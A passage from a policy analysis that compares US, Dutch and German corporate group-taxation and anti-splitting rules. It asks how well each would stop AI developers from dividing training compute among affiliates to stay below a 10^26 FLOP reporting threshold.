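Value is also hard to measure when a subsidiary's shares have no market price. In *Guidance Regarding Affiliation* (2004), the IRS promised not to challenge a group that had determined in good faith that it met the value requirement, or one that fell short only because different classes of stock had changed in relative value. The relief lasts until certain events occur, such as an issue of stock to an outsider.

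The relief is optional, so a group whose stake has fallen below 80 percent of a company's value may treat the company as outside the group, as long as it does so consistently. That choice is reasonable for a tax benefit, but it would not prevent threshold splitting. If P's share of a laboratory's value drifted from 81 to 79 percent, P would decline the relief and stop counting the laboratory's compute.

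### Options, convertible debt and uneven voting shares

To stop companies from disguising their stakes, the 1984 amendment directs the Treasury to write regulations that treat options to buy stock as exercised and convertible debt, which the lender can exchange for shares, as stock. It also requires rules that disregard changes in voting power that are out of proportion to changes in value. Only some of these rules exist. As of February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Outline of provisions* lists a detailed rule on options and similar interests but none on uneven voting power.

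The IRS's *Final Regs Defining Affiliated Group* (1992) introduced the options rule, which also covers convertible debt. Officials normally ignore such interests. They treat one as exercised only if the holder is reasonably certain to exercise it and using an option instead of stock would otherwise eliminate a substantial amount of federal income tax. Even then, it counts only toward value, not votes.

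In an IRS example, a parent owns all 100 shares of a subsidiary, and the subsidiary promises to pay an outsider 40 times any increase in the price of one share. If officials treat this promise as exercised, the outsider counts as holding 40 shares for the value test. The parent then has 100 of 140 shares, or about 71 percent, so the subsidiary is outside the group.

Both conditions suit cases where a company seeks a tax benefit without real ownership, but the second, which concerns tax savings, does not suit compute. P could sell 21 percent of A to a friendly investor and keep an option to buy the shares back after the training run. If P did this to avoid reporting, it might save no tax, and officials would then ignore the option and A would leave the group. A compute law would have to replace the tax condition with one about reporting duties, and count the option toward votes as well as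 value.

Because the rule on voting power is missing, A could leave P's group even more cheaply by issuing a new class of shares with 21 percent of the votes and 1 percent of the value. P would still have 99 percent of the value, but only 79 percent of the votes. The 1984 instruction to the Treasury describes almost exactly this case. Without the regulation, officials would have to argue that the new shares are not truly voting stock, which Lazar says the IRS may do when the gap between votes and value is extreme.

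### Who is left out

Section 1504 also excludes several kinds of corporation, no matter how much of their stock the parent owns. Special tax rules apply to most of them, so the exclusions have little to do with control.

| Outside the group | What this would mean for a compute count |
|---|---|
| Foreign corporations | A laboratory abroad would not count, and a foreign parent could not head a group |
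| Tax-exempt bodies | A nonprofit laboratory would not count, and a charity could not be the common parent of a business it owns |
| S corporations, whose shareholders pay the tax on their profits | If P had this status, it could not be the common parent |
| Regulated investment companies and real estate investment trusts | A fund that owns laboratories, or a trust that trains models in its own data centers, would be outside |
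| Life insurance companies | A life insurer's training compute would usually be outside, though life insurers can group with one another and a parent can elect to include them after five years |
| Certain export companies with a special tax status, known as DISCs | Little effect, unless one of them trained models |
| Partnerships, which the section does not name | A joint venture in this form would not count, and a laboratory owned through one would drop out of the chain |

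The exclusion of foreign corporations would be the most damaging. If P were an Irish company that owned all of A, B, C and D, the four would not form a group, because they would have no permitted common parent. The section's exception for wholly owned companies in Canada or Mexico that exist only to comply with local law on property would rarely help.

The test excludes partnerships because the Internal Revenue Code groups "corporations" and requires a member's stock to be "owned directly" by other members. If P owns a partnership that owns a laboratory, P does not own the laboratory's stock directly, so the laboratory is outside P's group.

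This matters less for income tax than it would for compute. Partners pay tax on their shares of a partnership's profit, so P's share reaches the group's return anyway. Training compute does not pass to partners this way, so if P held 99 percent of a partnership that used 9×10^25 FLOP, none of that compute would count toward P's group.

### The example group

Assume now that P and the four laboratories are all ordinary US corporations. Section 1504 puts only P and A in the same group. The group's total is therefore A's 4×10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold. The total is the same whether the companies train one model together or four separate ones.

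B narrowly fails both parts of the test. C fails because P has none of its votes, and buying every non-voting share in C would not change that. D fails because its owner, the founder, is a person, not a corporation. Placing a holding company between the founder and the two businesses would not put P and D in one group either, because the founder has only 60 percent of P.

Lowering both percentages to just over 50 would add only B, which is not enough to reach the threshold. The law would also have to add C because of the contract or D because of the founder, and no change to the percentages in section 1504 would do either.

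## Whether the all-or-nothing election prevents gaming

A group that passes the ownership test can still choose to file separate returns. Under section 1501 of the Internal Revenue Code, it may file a consolidated return only if every company that was a member at any time during the year consents to the Treasury's rules for such returns. Section 1502 gives the Treasury broad power to write those rules, partly to prevent tax avoidance.

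Once a group makes this election, it must include every eligible company and cannot switch back to separate returns just because that would be cheaper. A drafter worried about threshold splitting might want to copy this system, since a developer that must include all of its laboratories or none can't leave one out to lower its compute total.

### What a group accepts when it elects

In the first year, each subsidiary consents on a form. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing of consolidated returns*, if one member fails to join, the IRS taxes every company in the group separately unless the parent can show that the failure was a mistake. The IRS can also infer consent from a company's conduct, for example if the joint return included its income. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS PLR* (2025) describes a ruling in which the IRS treated a taxpayer as having filed the missing form, which let the group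 meet the requirements.

Groups would often prefer to choose which subsidiaries to include in a consolidated return. Kramer points out in *Reconsolidation of subsidiary corporations; waiver of the 60-month waiting period* that a profitable subsidiary filing alone can sometimes use old losses and tax credits that would go unused in a group with less income. But a group that files a consolidated return can't leave that subsidiary out. If it tries, the IRS calculates the whole group's tax as if the subsidiary were included.

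The election also binds later years. Regal, Inc. and its 19 wholly owned subsidiaries filed jointly for the year ending in January 1964 and separately for the next, without asking permission. The IRS demanded $64,347 more in tax. Regal argued in the U.S. Tax Court (*Regal, Inc. v. Commissioner*, 1969) that section 1501 lets a group choose again each year, because it refers to "a consolidated return" for "the taxable year". The judge disagreed. Groups had needed permission to switch back since 1921, and moving between the two methods could leave some income out or count it twice. In 1954, a House committee had called the election "a long-term decision".

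A company that leaves the group generally cannot return for five years, counted from the end of the tax year in which it left. Congress added this bar to the Internal Revenue Code in 1984 to stop a maneuver that Kramer describes. A profitable company would leave its group, join another with large unused losses, shelter its profits until those losses ran out, and then rejoin its original group.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Liability for tax*, each company that belonged to the group for any part of the year is also liable for the whole group's tax, and the companies cannot reduce that liability by private agreement. If three members of a group of four have no money, the IRS can collect the full amount from the fourth.

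One company, normally the parent, acts for all the others. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agent for the group*, this agent corresponds with the IRS, signs settlements and brings cases in the Tax Court, and its actions bind every member.

### Testing the argument against the example group

Tax consolidation rules would prevent threshold splitting only if the group elected to consolidate, every company the parent directs were eligible, and none could leave when it suited the parent. A compute law could not rely on any of these conditions.

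P would not elect to consolidate. Each of the four companies would then be counted separately, at 4×10^25 FLOP, and none would have to report. The consent rule would make matters worse, because any one laboratory could block the combined count for all of them by refusing. That does little harm in tax, where the group usually loses a benefit if a member refuses, but in a compute law the group would avoid reporting.

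A legislature could try to make the election attractive, perhaps by accepting one safety plan for the whole group instead of several. This might appeal to a business whose companies each exceed the threshold. But a business that has split its compute to keep every company below the threshold would gain nothing, because it has no safety plans to combine.

Even if P elected to consolidate, it would bring in only A, because the duty to include every company covers only eligible ones. B, C and D would stay outside. A developer could make each new laboratory ineligible from its first day, for example by setting it up as a partnership or a foreign company. An existing member can also become ineligible. Kramer notes that a subsidiary may leave a group by acquiring a special tax status, such as that of a real estate investment trust.

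Members can also leave without permission. Regal lost because its group tried to stop filing jointly while the ownership stayed the same. If it had sold a little over a fifth of one subsidiary's voting stock, that subsidiary would have left the group automatically. Companies often sell stock like this for ordinary business reasons, such as raising money. In a ruling by the IRS (2002), a subsidiary left its group through a public share offering. The parent later decided that the shares were undervalued, and both companies bought enough of them to bring the parent's stake back above the required level. The IRS waived the five-year bar.

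A sale can end the election. A group continues only if the parent keeps at least one subsidiary from one year to the next. P's tax group consists of P and A, so if P sold 21 percent of A, no group would remain the following year. P could then choose again with any new group it formed.

The IRS may also let a whole group stop filing jointly for "good cause". It ordinarily agrees when a change in the law has made joint filing substantially more expensive than separate filing, and it can give permission to all groups at once. After the Treasury restricted losses on the sale of subsidiaries' stock, the IRS set up a procedure for groups to stop filing jointly from the tax year that included November 19, 1990, according to Tax Notes' *Final Modified Loss Disallowance Regs Reject Tracing Approach*. This is fair to taxpayers who chose joint filing under milder rules, but the same exception in a compute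 law would let developers opt out of combined counting whenever the regulator made the duties stricter.

Leaving a tax group costs money, because the other members can no longer use the departing company's losses and the group may have to pay tax it had deferred on gains from internal sales. A compute law with the same ownership test would have the same deterrent, since a share sale that took a laboratory out of the compute count would also take it out of the tax group. Suppose a laboratory loses $2 billion a year and its parent has enough profit to absorb the loss. At the 21 percent federal rate, joint filing saves the group $420 million in tax that year, which is a large sum to give up to avoid reporting. But the deterrent disappears if the parent has no profits, and it never applies to a laboratory that was ineligible to join the group from the start.

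The five-year bar does not stop a company from leaving, and copying it into a compute law would create a serious loophole. Suppose that P owned all of A, B, C and D, and that the law counted their 1.6×10^26 FLOP together. P then sells 21 percent of C and 21 percent of D to a friendly investor, which lowers the group's total to 8×10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. A month later P buys the shares back. Under the bar, C and D would stay out of the count for five years, even though P again owned every share.

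### Why the incentives run the other way

The election works in tax because companies usually want to be in the group. According to *The Taxation of Intercompany Income*, the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee both favored keeping joint filing in 1934 but taxing the groups that used it at a higher rate. They evidently expected some groups to file jointly even at that rate.

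The waivers of the five-year bar are further evidence of this. Kramer counted about 100 rulings in which the IRS let companies return early. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2002-32* (2002), which replaced a 1991 procedure, makes the waiver automatic for most companies that declare, under penalty of perjury, that leaving and returning saved no federal tax. The IRS estimated that about 20 companies would use the procedure and that the paperwork would take each of them around five hours. A developer would be very unlikely to file a similar application to have more of its compute counted.

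Tax consolidation rules therefore mainly restrict which companies may enter a group, through a high ownership test, a list of excluded companies and a waiting period before rejoining. A compute law would mainly need to restrict which companies may leave, so its drafters would want membership to be easy to acquire and hard to lose, with doubtful cases counted inside the group.

When a tax break goes to each company separately, as with the multiple surtax exemptions that corporate groups could elect from 1964, a large business may do better by staying divided. This is the tax situation most like a compute threshold, and an election to consolidate is a poor defense against it because a group that benefits from staying divided can choose not to consolidate.

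Joint returns were once compulsory under a different ownership test. The Revenue Act of 1918 required corporations to file them if substantially all their stock was "owned or controlled by the same interests", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Handy & Harman v. Burnet* (1931). That wording could cover sister companies, but probably not D, because people other than the founder own 40 percent of P.

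When joint filing became optional in 1921, the Commissioner of Internal Revenue could still reassign income and deductions among businesses under the same control, whichever kind of return they filed. *The Taxation of Intercompany Income* credits this power, rather than the election, with protecting the government while taxpayers had the choice.

### What would still be useful without the election

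A compute law could drop the election and count affiliates together whether or not they agreed. It would also need to define membership more broadly than the tax code does. With that broader definition, several of the tax rules would be worth keeping.

The rule of full inclusion is the easiest to adapt. If P's report left out a laboratory that belonged to the group, the regulator would add that laboratory's compute anyway, just as the IRS adds an omitted subsidiary's income. Under the regulation on joint filing, when companies that should have filed jointly file separately, their returns don't start the IRS's time limit for assessing the joint tax unless each return explains why the group thought a joint return was unnecessary. A similar rule would stop a developer from filing four separate reports that don't mention the common owner and waiting for the time limit to expire.

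The rules for when a group continues after a reorganization need more work. The tax rules already treat a group as continuing through some reorganizations. If a new holding company acquires the group's parent, P, in exchange for its own shares, and P's old shareholders end up with more than half of the holding company's value, the group continues with the holding company as its parent. A compute law should have the same rule, because otherwise a developer could escape its record by placing a new holding company above P.

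For individual laboratories, the law would have to reverse the five-year bar, so that a laboratory that left the group stayed in the count for a set period unless its parent had actually given up control. A fair sale price would not prove this, since P could sell 21 percent of A at the market price and still run it. A better question comes from the IRS's 2002 procedure, which requires the group of a company that cannot get the automatic waiver to state whether any member had "effective control" of the company while it was formally outside the group. The procedure does not define the phrase, and the answer is only one item in an application, whereas it would be the main issue in a compute law.

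A genuine sale should end the parent's responsibility for what the laboratory does afterward, but not for what it did before. Section 1501 treats income this way, since the joint return includes a departing member's income for the part of the year in which it belonged to the group. Under a yearly developer-level threshold, the operations the laboratory performed before the sale would also stay in the parent's total.

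The single agent would fill a gap in New York's law, which may treat companies acting in concert as one person but does not specify which of them must report. The agent would need supervision, though. The IRS's *Regulations Revising Rules Regarding Agency for a Consolidated Group* (2015) explains that the earlier rules gave officials no way to replace an agent that neglected its duties, so they might have had to deal with every member separately, and it was unclear who should receive a refund. The IRS can now appoint another member instead, replace a foreign agent, and request information from any member after notifying the agent in writing. A compute regulator would especially need the power to request information from members, because P does no training and the people who know what happened in a training run work for the laboratories.

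Shared liability would prevent a developer from giving the reporting duty to a company with no money and letting it take the fines, but it becomes harder to justify as the group gets larger. In a tax group, outsiders own at most a fifth of each subsidiary, excluding plain preferred stock, so they bear little of the cost when one member pays another's tax. If a compute group included C, however, the outside investors who hold 51 percent of C's value and all its votes could end up paying for P's failure to file a report.

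The tax regulation makes one such concession. If a subsidiary has left the group through a genuine sale at fair value before the IRS assesses additional tax, the IRS may limit its claim against the subsidiary to the subsidiary's share of that tax, provided this doesn't endanger collection of the rest. A compute law could similarly hold P and A liable for the whole fine, and B and C liable only for failing to give P accurate figures about their own training.

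## Group taxation in the Netherlands and Germany

A US group that files jointly must include every eligible subsidiary. A Dutch group can choose its members one at a time, and a German group forms only after the parent and the subsidiary sign a contract to transfer profits. The Netherlands and Germany both let companies deduct interest freely below a fixed amount. Both governments drafted rules to stop businesses from splitting to stay under that amount, but neither rule became law.

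### The Dutch fiscal unity

Article 15 of the Dutch Corporate Income Tax Act 1969 creates the fiscal unity (*fiscale eenheid*), which treats a parent and its subsidiary as one taxpayer. The main conditions in the 2002 text (Staatsblad, 2002) are that the parent has legal and economic ownership of at least 95 percent of the subsidiary's nominal paid-up share capital and that both companies request the treatment. The subsidiary's activities and assets then count as the parent's, and the parent pays the tax.

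Legal ownership means holding title to the shares, while economic ownership means bearing the gains and losses on them. A policy decree in the Staatscourant (2024), the government gazette, requires the parent to have both in full. If P held title to every share in A but had promised an outsider all the gains and losses on a tenth of them, P would have full ownership of only 90 percent of the shares and would fail the test.

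Nominal capital is the face value of the shares, which may have little to do with what they earn. The implementing decree, reproduced in Belastingtips.nl's *Besluit fiscale eenheid 2003*, therefore adds a condition for subsidiaries with several classes of shares. The parent's shares must together always carry a right to at least 95 percent of the profit and 95 percent of the assets. Tang's thesis on the regime also lists voting rights as a separate part of the ownership test.

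The Dutch rule for chains of subsidiaries resembles the American one. According to an explanatory memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a subsidiary's own subsidiary can join a fiscal unity if a member of the unity holds its shares directly. A foreign company with a permanent establishment in the Netherlands can also join under certain conditions, whereas the US test excludes foreign corporations. *Verzoek fiscale eenheid deel B*, the tax administration's request form, mentions a unity between sister companies. This still requires a company above them with a 95 percent holding, so it doesn't cover companies whose common owner is a person, such as P's founder.

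The biggest difference from US law is that the parent requests a fiscal unity for each subsidiary separately. If P owned ten laboratories outright, it could request a fiscal unity with three of them and leave the other seven as separate taxpayers. It could also remove one of the three later.

A group has reasons to leave some companies out of a fiscal unity. The legal publisher Sdu's *Practice note Fiscale eenheid vpb* warns that a fiscal unity can use the low tax rate on the first slice of profit only once a year. The tax administration also adds up the members' investments when it calculates a deduction meant for small investors, so the group may lose some or all of it. In effect, companies that join a fiscal unity agree to aggregation for these thresholds, and those that would lose by it can stay out.

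### The German Organschaft

Sections 14 to 19 of Germany's Corporation Tax Act set out the *Organschaft*, under which a subsidiary's income counts as its parent's. The parent needs only a majority of the subsidiary's voting rights, held directly or through other companies, but the two must also have a profit-transfer agreement. Under this agreement, the subsidiary hands over its whole profit and the parent covers the subsidiary's losses. The agreement must run for at least five years, as the German finance ministry repeated in *Körperschaftsteuerliche Organschaft (§ 14 KStG); Mindestlaufzeit des Gewinnabführungsvertrags, Personengesellschaft als Organträger* (2026).

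A parent that owns 80 percent of a company, as the American test requires, or 95 percent, as the Dutch test requires, is entitled to most of the company's profit. A German parent with 51 percent of the votes may not be, so German law requires it to take on the subsidiary's profits and losses by contract before it can use those losses on its own return.

The companies must carry out the agreement as well as sign it. In *Anerkennung einer körperschaftsteuerrechtlichen Organschaft bei tatsächlicher Durchführung des Gewinnabführungsvertrags* (2022), the Nuremberg tax court accepted an agreement that the companies began to carry out later than the contract provided, because they still did so for at least five years. The case then went to the Federal Fiscal Court on appeal.

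A simple majority of votes does not always meet the voting requirement for an Organschaft. PwC's *Finanzielle Eingliederung bei qualifizierten Mehrheitserfordernissen* describes a company whose shareholders generally needed 91 percent of the votes to pass a resolution. The tax office refused to recognize an Organschaft, and the Federal Fiscal Court agreed, although the statutory phrase "majority of voting rights" could mean a simple majority in every case.

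The American judges in *Alumax* reasoned similarly, and the result again kept a company out of a group. P could use this decision to exclude B. If B's articles required 80 percent of the votes for ordinary resolutions, P's 79 percent would no longer be enough. This would give the minority shareholders a real veto, but P could choose shareholders who were unlikely to use it.

Germany's value-added tax has its own Organschaft, which applies without companies having to apply or sign anything. Under section 2 of the VAT Act, a company is treated as part of its parent's business if the facts as a whole show that it is tied to that business financially, economically and organisationally. The financial tie normally requires the parent to hold a majority of the votes. The economic tie exists when the two businesses support each other. The organisational tie exists when the parent can impose its will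 on the company's daily management, for example because the same people run both companies.

If all three ties exist, the companies form a group by law, even if they would prefer to stay separate or have never considered forming one. This removes the main weakness of an election. But a test based on so many facts is harder to apply in advance, and a developer might learn only from an audit that it had belonged to a group.

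### The example group under the three regimes

Suppose that P and its four laboratories are all Dutch companies, or all German ones.

| Regime | Stake P needs | What else the regime requires | Laboratories in P's group | Combined compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch fiscal unity | 95% | A joint request with each subsidiary | A | 4×10^25 FLOP |
| German Organschaft | A majority of the votes | A profit-transfer agreement for at least five years | A and B | 8×10^25 FLOP |
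| German VAT group | Normally a majority of the votes | Economic and organisational ties | A and B, if P runs them | 8×10^25 FLOP |

None of these totals reaches 10^26 FLOP. Under the first two regimes, P could avoid having a group by not making a request or not signing an agreement.

C fails the German income-tax test even though P directs its training by contract. German law requires P to hold a majority of the votes in C and to have a contract that transfers C's profit to P. P has no votes in C, and C's promise to train whatever P orders does not transfer any profit.

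D could join a German group if the founder headed it, though this would be unusual. An individual can head an Organschaft if the shares belong to a business that the person runs in Germany. If the founder had such a business, they could sign agreements with P and D, and P could sign agreements with A and B. The group would then include three laboratories and 1.2×10^26 FLOP. But this would take four separate agreements, and nobody trying to stay below a compute threshold would sign them.

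### How Dutch companies multiply the low rate

Dutch companies pay a lower tax rate on profit up to a fixed amount. In 2022 the rate was 15 percent on the first €395,000 and 25.8 percent above that, so the lower rate saved a company up to €42,660. The lower rate applies once per tax return. A business with €1.58 million in profit would have saved €42,660 as one company and €170,640 as four equal companies outside a fiscal unity.

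Members of parliament asked the government how often businesses were doing this. The finance ministry's answer, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), shows a clear trend in the number of tax returns:

| | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax returns | 650,000 | 909,000 |
| Returns filed by fiscal unities | 103,000 | 93,000 |
| New separate taxpayers in the year | 52,000 | 87,000 |
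| Share of these that the tax administration placed in an existing file | 74.2% | 81.3% |

An existing file usually means an existing business, so most of the new taxpayers were probably additional companies in existing groups. The ministry concluded that groups were setting up new companies more often and therefore using the low rate several times. It could not establish that the low rate was the reason, since businesses also separate their activities to limit liability or satisfy a bank.

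The ministry looked for a tax motive by comparing profitable and unprofitable fiscal unities, because only a profitable one gains from an extra low-rate bracket. Until 2019, companies left unprofitable unities at a higher rate than profitable ones. This reversed in 2020 as the tax benefit grew, and by 2021 the rate for profitable unities was more than twice the rate for unprofitable ones. The change is consistent with splitting, but part of the gap arose because departures from unprofitable unities fell sharply. The ministry thinks this was probably because pandemic support kept companies out of bankruptcy, one of the ways a company leaves a unity. The ministry also expected fewer companies to join profitable unities, but found no clear drop in 2020 or 2021.

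More direct evidence came in 2024, when the government reported on an inventory of notable tax arrangements in answers to questions from the Tweede Kamer. The inventory, drawn from tax specialists, ministry staff and a public consultation, included several cases in which taxpayers deliberately arranged their affairs to use the low rate, for example by splitting up companies. These cases show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

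The government responded by reducing the tax benefit of splitting. From 2023 it raised the low rate to 19 percent and lowered the limit to €200,000, which cut the maximum benefit to €13,600. Belastingdienst's *Invoeringstoetsen*, the tax administration's review of the change, lists closing a budget gap as the main purpose and discouraging splitting as another. Five tax advisers and five business associations were interviewed for the review, and they reported that advisers seldom recommend splitting because it takes time and money. The number of taxpayers kept rising and the number of fiscal unities kept falling, and the tax administration could not tell whether the change had affected behavior.

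The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), a government research institute, then evaluated the low rate, which cost about €3 billion in 2024. *Evaluatie verlaagd tarief in de vennootschapsbelasting* (van Essen, Griffioen and Lejour, 2024), written for the bureau, found that about 1,000 to 2,000 companies, out of some 390,000 profitable ones in 2021, kept their profit just below the limit. When the limit rose from €200,000 to €245,000 that year, the cluster of companies moved with it, so tax was clearly the motive. But a company can stay below the limit without splitting, by claiming more deductions. The researchers could not observe splits directly, because a company's anonymous number in the data changes when it leaves a fiscal unity or divides.

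Van Essen and colleagues think companies currently have limited incentive to split, because the tax benefit, which they put at €10,000, does not cover the cost of splitting for many companies. They also note that breaking up a fiscal unity costs nothing. The procedure itself is free, but the ministry points out that the group can then no longer set one company's losses against another's profit and may owe tax on internal sales.

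If a law counted training compute by fiscal unity, a developer that already owned four companies could separate them on paper without the expense of dividing its working laboratory.

Belgium limits its low rate differently, according to the CPB report. To qualify, a company must meet size limits and other conditions, and individuals must own more than half of its shares. A and B would lose the low rate because P owns most of their shares, so P could not multiply the benefit through subsidiaries. D would meet the ownership condition because the founder owns it personally.

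### The €1 million interest threshold

Dutch law also limits how much interest a company can deduct from its taxable profit. Under a policy decree in the Staatscourant (2025), a company can deduct net interest (interest paid minus interest received) up to 24.5 percent of its adjusted profit or €1 million, whichever is higher. Adjusted profit is roughly profit before interest, tax and depreciation.

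Suppose a property business has €4 million in adjusted profit and €4 million in net interest. As one company, it can deduct only €1 million of that interest, because 24.5 percent of its adjusted profit is €980,000, which is below the €1 million threshold. If it divides its buildings and loans equally among four separate taxpayers, each can deduct €1 million, so the business can deduct all its interest.

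Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, describes this practice. It occurs mainly in private equity and in structures involving foreign sovereign wealth funds, property funds and pension funds. Rental property suits it because rents are steady enough to support large debts. The tax administration was dealing with several dozen such companies. An internal memo, Ministerie van Financiën's *Uitkomsten vervolgonderzoek naar grondslaguitholling door excessieve financieringsconstructies met aan derden verhuurd vastgoed* (2026), estimates that there are probably many more.

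Dutch officials have had little success with general anti-abuse law. They can argue that the loans are not on market terms, which takes a lot of work, or rely on *fraus legis* (abuse of law), which requires them to prove an intention to avoid tax. The ministry expects most of the structures to survive unless a specific rule is introduced. Officials often know who owns the companies and still struggle to win, which is evidence against Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggestion that existing doctrines such as veil piercing could deal with developers that split their spending.

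In 2023 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that it had acknowledged the risk of splitting when it introduced the limit in 2019, and that from January 1, 2025 it would withdraw the €1 million threshold from companies that rent out property. The proposal had no test for splitting, so a company with a single building and no affiliates would have lost the threshold too. In *Reactie pakket Belastingplan 2025* (2024), the Dutch association of tax advisers (NOB) expressed serious doubts about the proposal's effectiveness.

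Parliament removed the measure before it took effect. Two members, Vermeer and Van Eijk, proposed the amendment because they were concerned, among other things, about the effect on small property investors and housing associations when the country wanted more homes. According to the ministry's memo, eleven parties voted for it and four against.

The ministry then studied three alternatives, partly by looking at how Belgium, Denmark and Finland handle the same problem.

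| Option | Taxpayers it would apply to | The ministry's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| No €1 million threshold for a company with at least five related entities | About 15,000 | Too broad, since most of them are not eroding the tax base through property |
| A threshold of €200,000 for property companies that pay more than that in interest to related entities | About 1,000 | Does not stop investors from disguising their own capital as loans |
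| No deduction for interest on group loans used for rental property, unless the company proves that it is not eroding the tax base | About 15,000, of whom about 500 would actually lose deductions | Too many requests for the tax administration to handle |

In June 2026 the state secretary declined to choose among the options, because the European Commission was about to propose changes to the directive on which the interest limit is based. The memo also said the property sector would probably resist any new measure.

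The first option is the closest to a compute rule, because it is based on the group a company belongs to. Broadly, two entities would be related if there was a one-third interest between them, and the definition would also cover investors who act as a cooperating group. One-third is a far lower threshold than the fiscal unity's 95 percent. P would be related to B, and perhaps to C, depending on whether non-voting shares worth 49 percent count as an interest.

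Even so, the first option would not cover the example group. P and its laboratories are five companies, so each has at most four related entities, one fewer than the rule requires. A developer can choose how many companies it uses, and four are enough to stay below 10^26 FLOP.

The objection that the option is too broad is weaker for compute. The option would remove the threshold for every company in a qualifying group, including groups with modest interest costs. A compute law could instead keep the threshold and apply it to the companies' combined compute. Ordinary business groups would then have nothing to report, because very few come near 10^26 FLOP.

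### Germany's abandoned rule against fragmentation

A company near the threshold gains more from splitting under Germany's interest limit than under the Dutch one. Ebner Stolz, an advisory firm, explained in January 2024 that a German business can normally deduct net interest only up to 30 percent of its tax-adjusted profit before interest and depreciation, but the limit doesn't apply if its net interest is below €3 million. A company with €2.9 million in net interest can therefore deduct all of it, while one with €3 million may lose most of its deduction. In the Netherlands, a company that crosses the threshold still deducts its first €1 million. Compute thresholds resemble the German rule, because a developer that crosses one takes on all the duties at once.

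In 2023 the German government drafted a rule to prevent businesses from using the €3 million exemption more than once. According to PwC's *Bundeskabinett beschließt Regierungsentwurf zum Wachstumschancengesetz*, similar businesses would have had to share one exemption if they were under common management or the controlling influence of the same person or group.

The rule was removed during the legislative process. The parliamentary group of the Free Democrats (FDP-Fraktion), then part of the governing coalition, took credit for the removal in its *Infopapier zum Wachstumschancengesetz* (2023). The same passage mentions balancing tax fairness against excessive bureaucracy and double taxation. Those concerns may explain why the party opposed the rule, but the passage presents the removal as a further achievement, so the reason remains uncertain.

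The bill that the Bundestag, the federal parliament, approved in November 2023 still contained the €3 million exemption, according to PwC's *Bundestag verabschiedet Wachstumschancengesetz*. The coalition then moved changes to the interest limit into a separate law on credit markets. It expected these changes to raise about €130 million a year, according to PwC's *Teilweise Umsetzung von Inhalten des Wachstumschancengesetzes im Kreditzweitmarktförderungsgesetz*. That estimate covers the interest-limit changes, so it doesn't measure how much tax Germany loses through splitting.

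The abandoned draft would have suited the example group much better than either country's group taxation system. It required no request, contract or fixed percentage of shares. Because it referred to a controlling *person*, it could have linked D to A and B through the founder, for a total of 1.2×10^26 FLOP. C might also have been included if P's power to direct C's training amounted to a controlling influence.

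The draft's requirement that businesses be "similar" could create a loophole if it were copied into a compute law. Four laboratories that all train models are plainly similar businesses. But a developer could assign pre-training to one company, reinforcement learning to another and synthetic data production to a third, then argue that they are in different lines of work. A compute law could avoid this argument by dropping the similarity requirement and counting all training compute under common control.

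## Mandatory aggregation under the US controlled-group rules

The Dutch and German governments failed to bring their rules against splitting into force, but the United States succeeded in 1969, after almost two decades of argument over a tax break that each corporation received separately. This tax break is the closest historical parallel to a compute threshold, because a business could claim it repeatedly by registering more companies.

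### A lower rate for every corporation

In 1950, Congress divided the corporate income tax into a basic tax on all profit and a surtax on profit above $25,000. Each corporation had its own $25,000 exemption from the surtax. By 1969 the rate was 22 percent on the first $25,000 and 48 percent on the rest, so the exemption saved a corporation up to $6,500 a year, according to the Senate Finance Committee's report *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969). At those rates, a business with $100,000 in profit would owe $41,500 as one corporation but $22,000 if it were split into four equal corporations.

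Congress knew about the problem almost from the start. James Riddell, a lawyer for shoe chains and consumer lenders, testified at the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969) hearing on September 12 that the House had voted in 1951 to limit related corporations to a single exemption. He said the Senate removed the limit because many businesses had formed separate companies long before the exemption existed, either to satisfy state law or to keep a risky venture from endangering the rest.

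Congress instead passed a narrow rule against dividing an existing business. If a corporation transferred property to a new company under the same control, the new company lost its exemption unless it could prove that getting the exemption was not a major purpose of the transfer. The rule did not cover transfers of money, so a parent could give cash to a new subsidiary. Under the original regulations, the subsidiary could use that cash to buy the parent's inventory and still claim an exemption. The same gap in a compute law would be large, because a developer can give a new company money to rent chips without transferring any property.

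In 1963 Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon proposed that companies with 80 percent common ownership share a single exemption. The Treasury expected this to raise $120 million a year. Dillon accepted that many businesses had good reasons for using several companies, but did not think this justified treating each one as an independent small business.

### The choice that Congress sold in 1964

The 1964 law limited a controlled group to one surtax exemption but let it elect to keep one for each company. A group that made this election paid an extra 6 percent tax on each company's first $25,000 of profit, which reduced the largest saving per company from $6,500 to $5,000. The business with four equal corporations would now owe $28,000, still $13,500 less than with a single exemption. The Senate Finance Committee calculated that the election generally saved tax once a group's combined profit exceeded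 about $32,500.

A fee this low couldn't stop splitting. A compute law that let developers pay to have their companies counted separately would have the same weakness, unless the fee were higher than the cost of meeting the safety duties it replaced.

The more lasting change in 1964 was the move from motive tests to percentage tests. Officials had previously had to examine why an owner had formed several companies, but under the new law they needed to check only who owned the stock. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co* (1982), the majority noted that the motive rules remained in force but that the percentage tests had proved more effective. The Dutch difficulties with abuse of law also suggest that percentage tests work better than motive tests.

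### The retailers' defense

By 1969 the House had voted to phase out the election, and the businesses that relied on it took their case to the Senate. Walter Pozen, speaking for the National Retail Merchants Association, presented their main argument to the Senate Finance Committee. He said a national chain was really a large number of small local shops, and each should be compared with the independent shop down the street. An independent shop with $25,000 in profit paid $5,500 in tax. A chain's shop with the same profit paid $7,000 under the 1964 rules and would pay $12,000 if another member of the group used the exemption.

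The accountant Leon Stock supplied figures for nine retail chains, with between 32 and 456 stores each, at the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969) hearing of September 29. The largest chain earned about $4,000 per store after tax, and 119 of its stores lost money. Another chain, with 110 stores and $14 million in sales, earned $679,000 after tax, or $6,172 per store. Stock said the chain's total gave a misleading impression, but the total was the relevant figure if the exemption was meant for small businesses.

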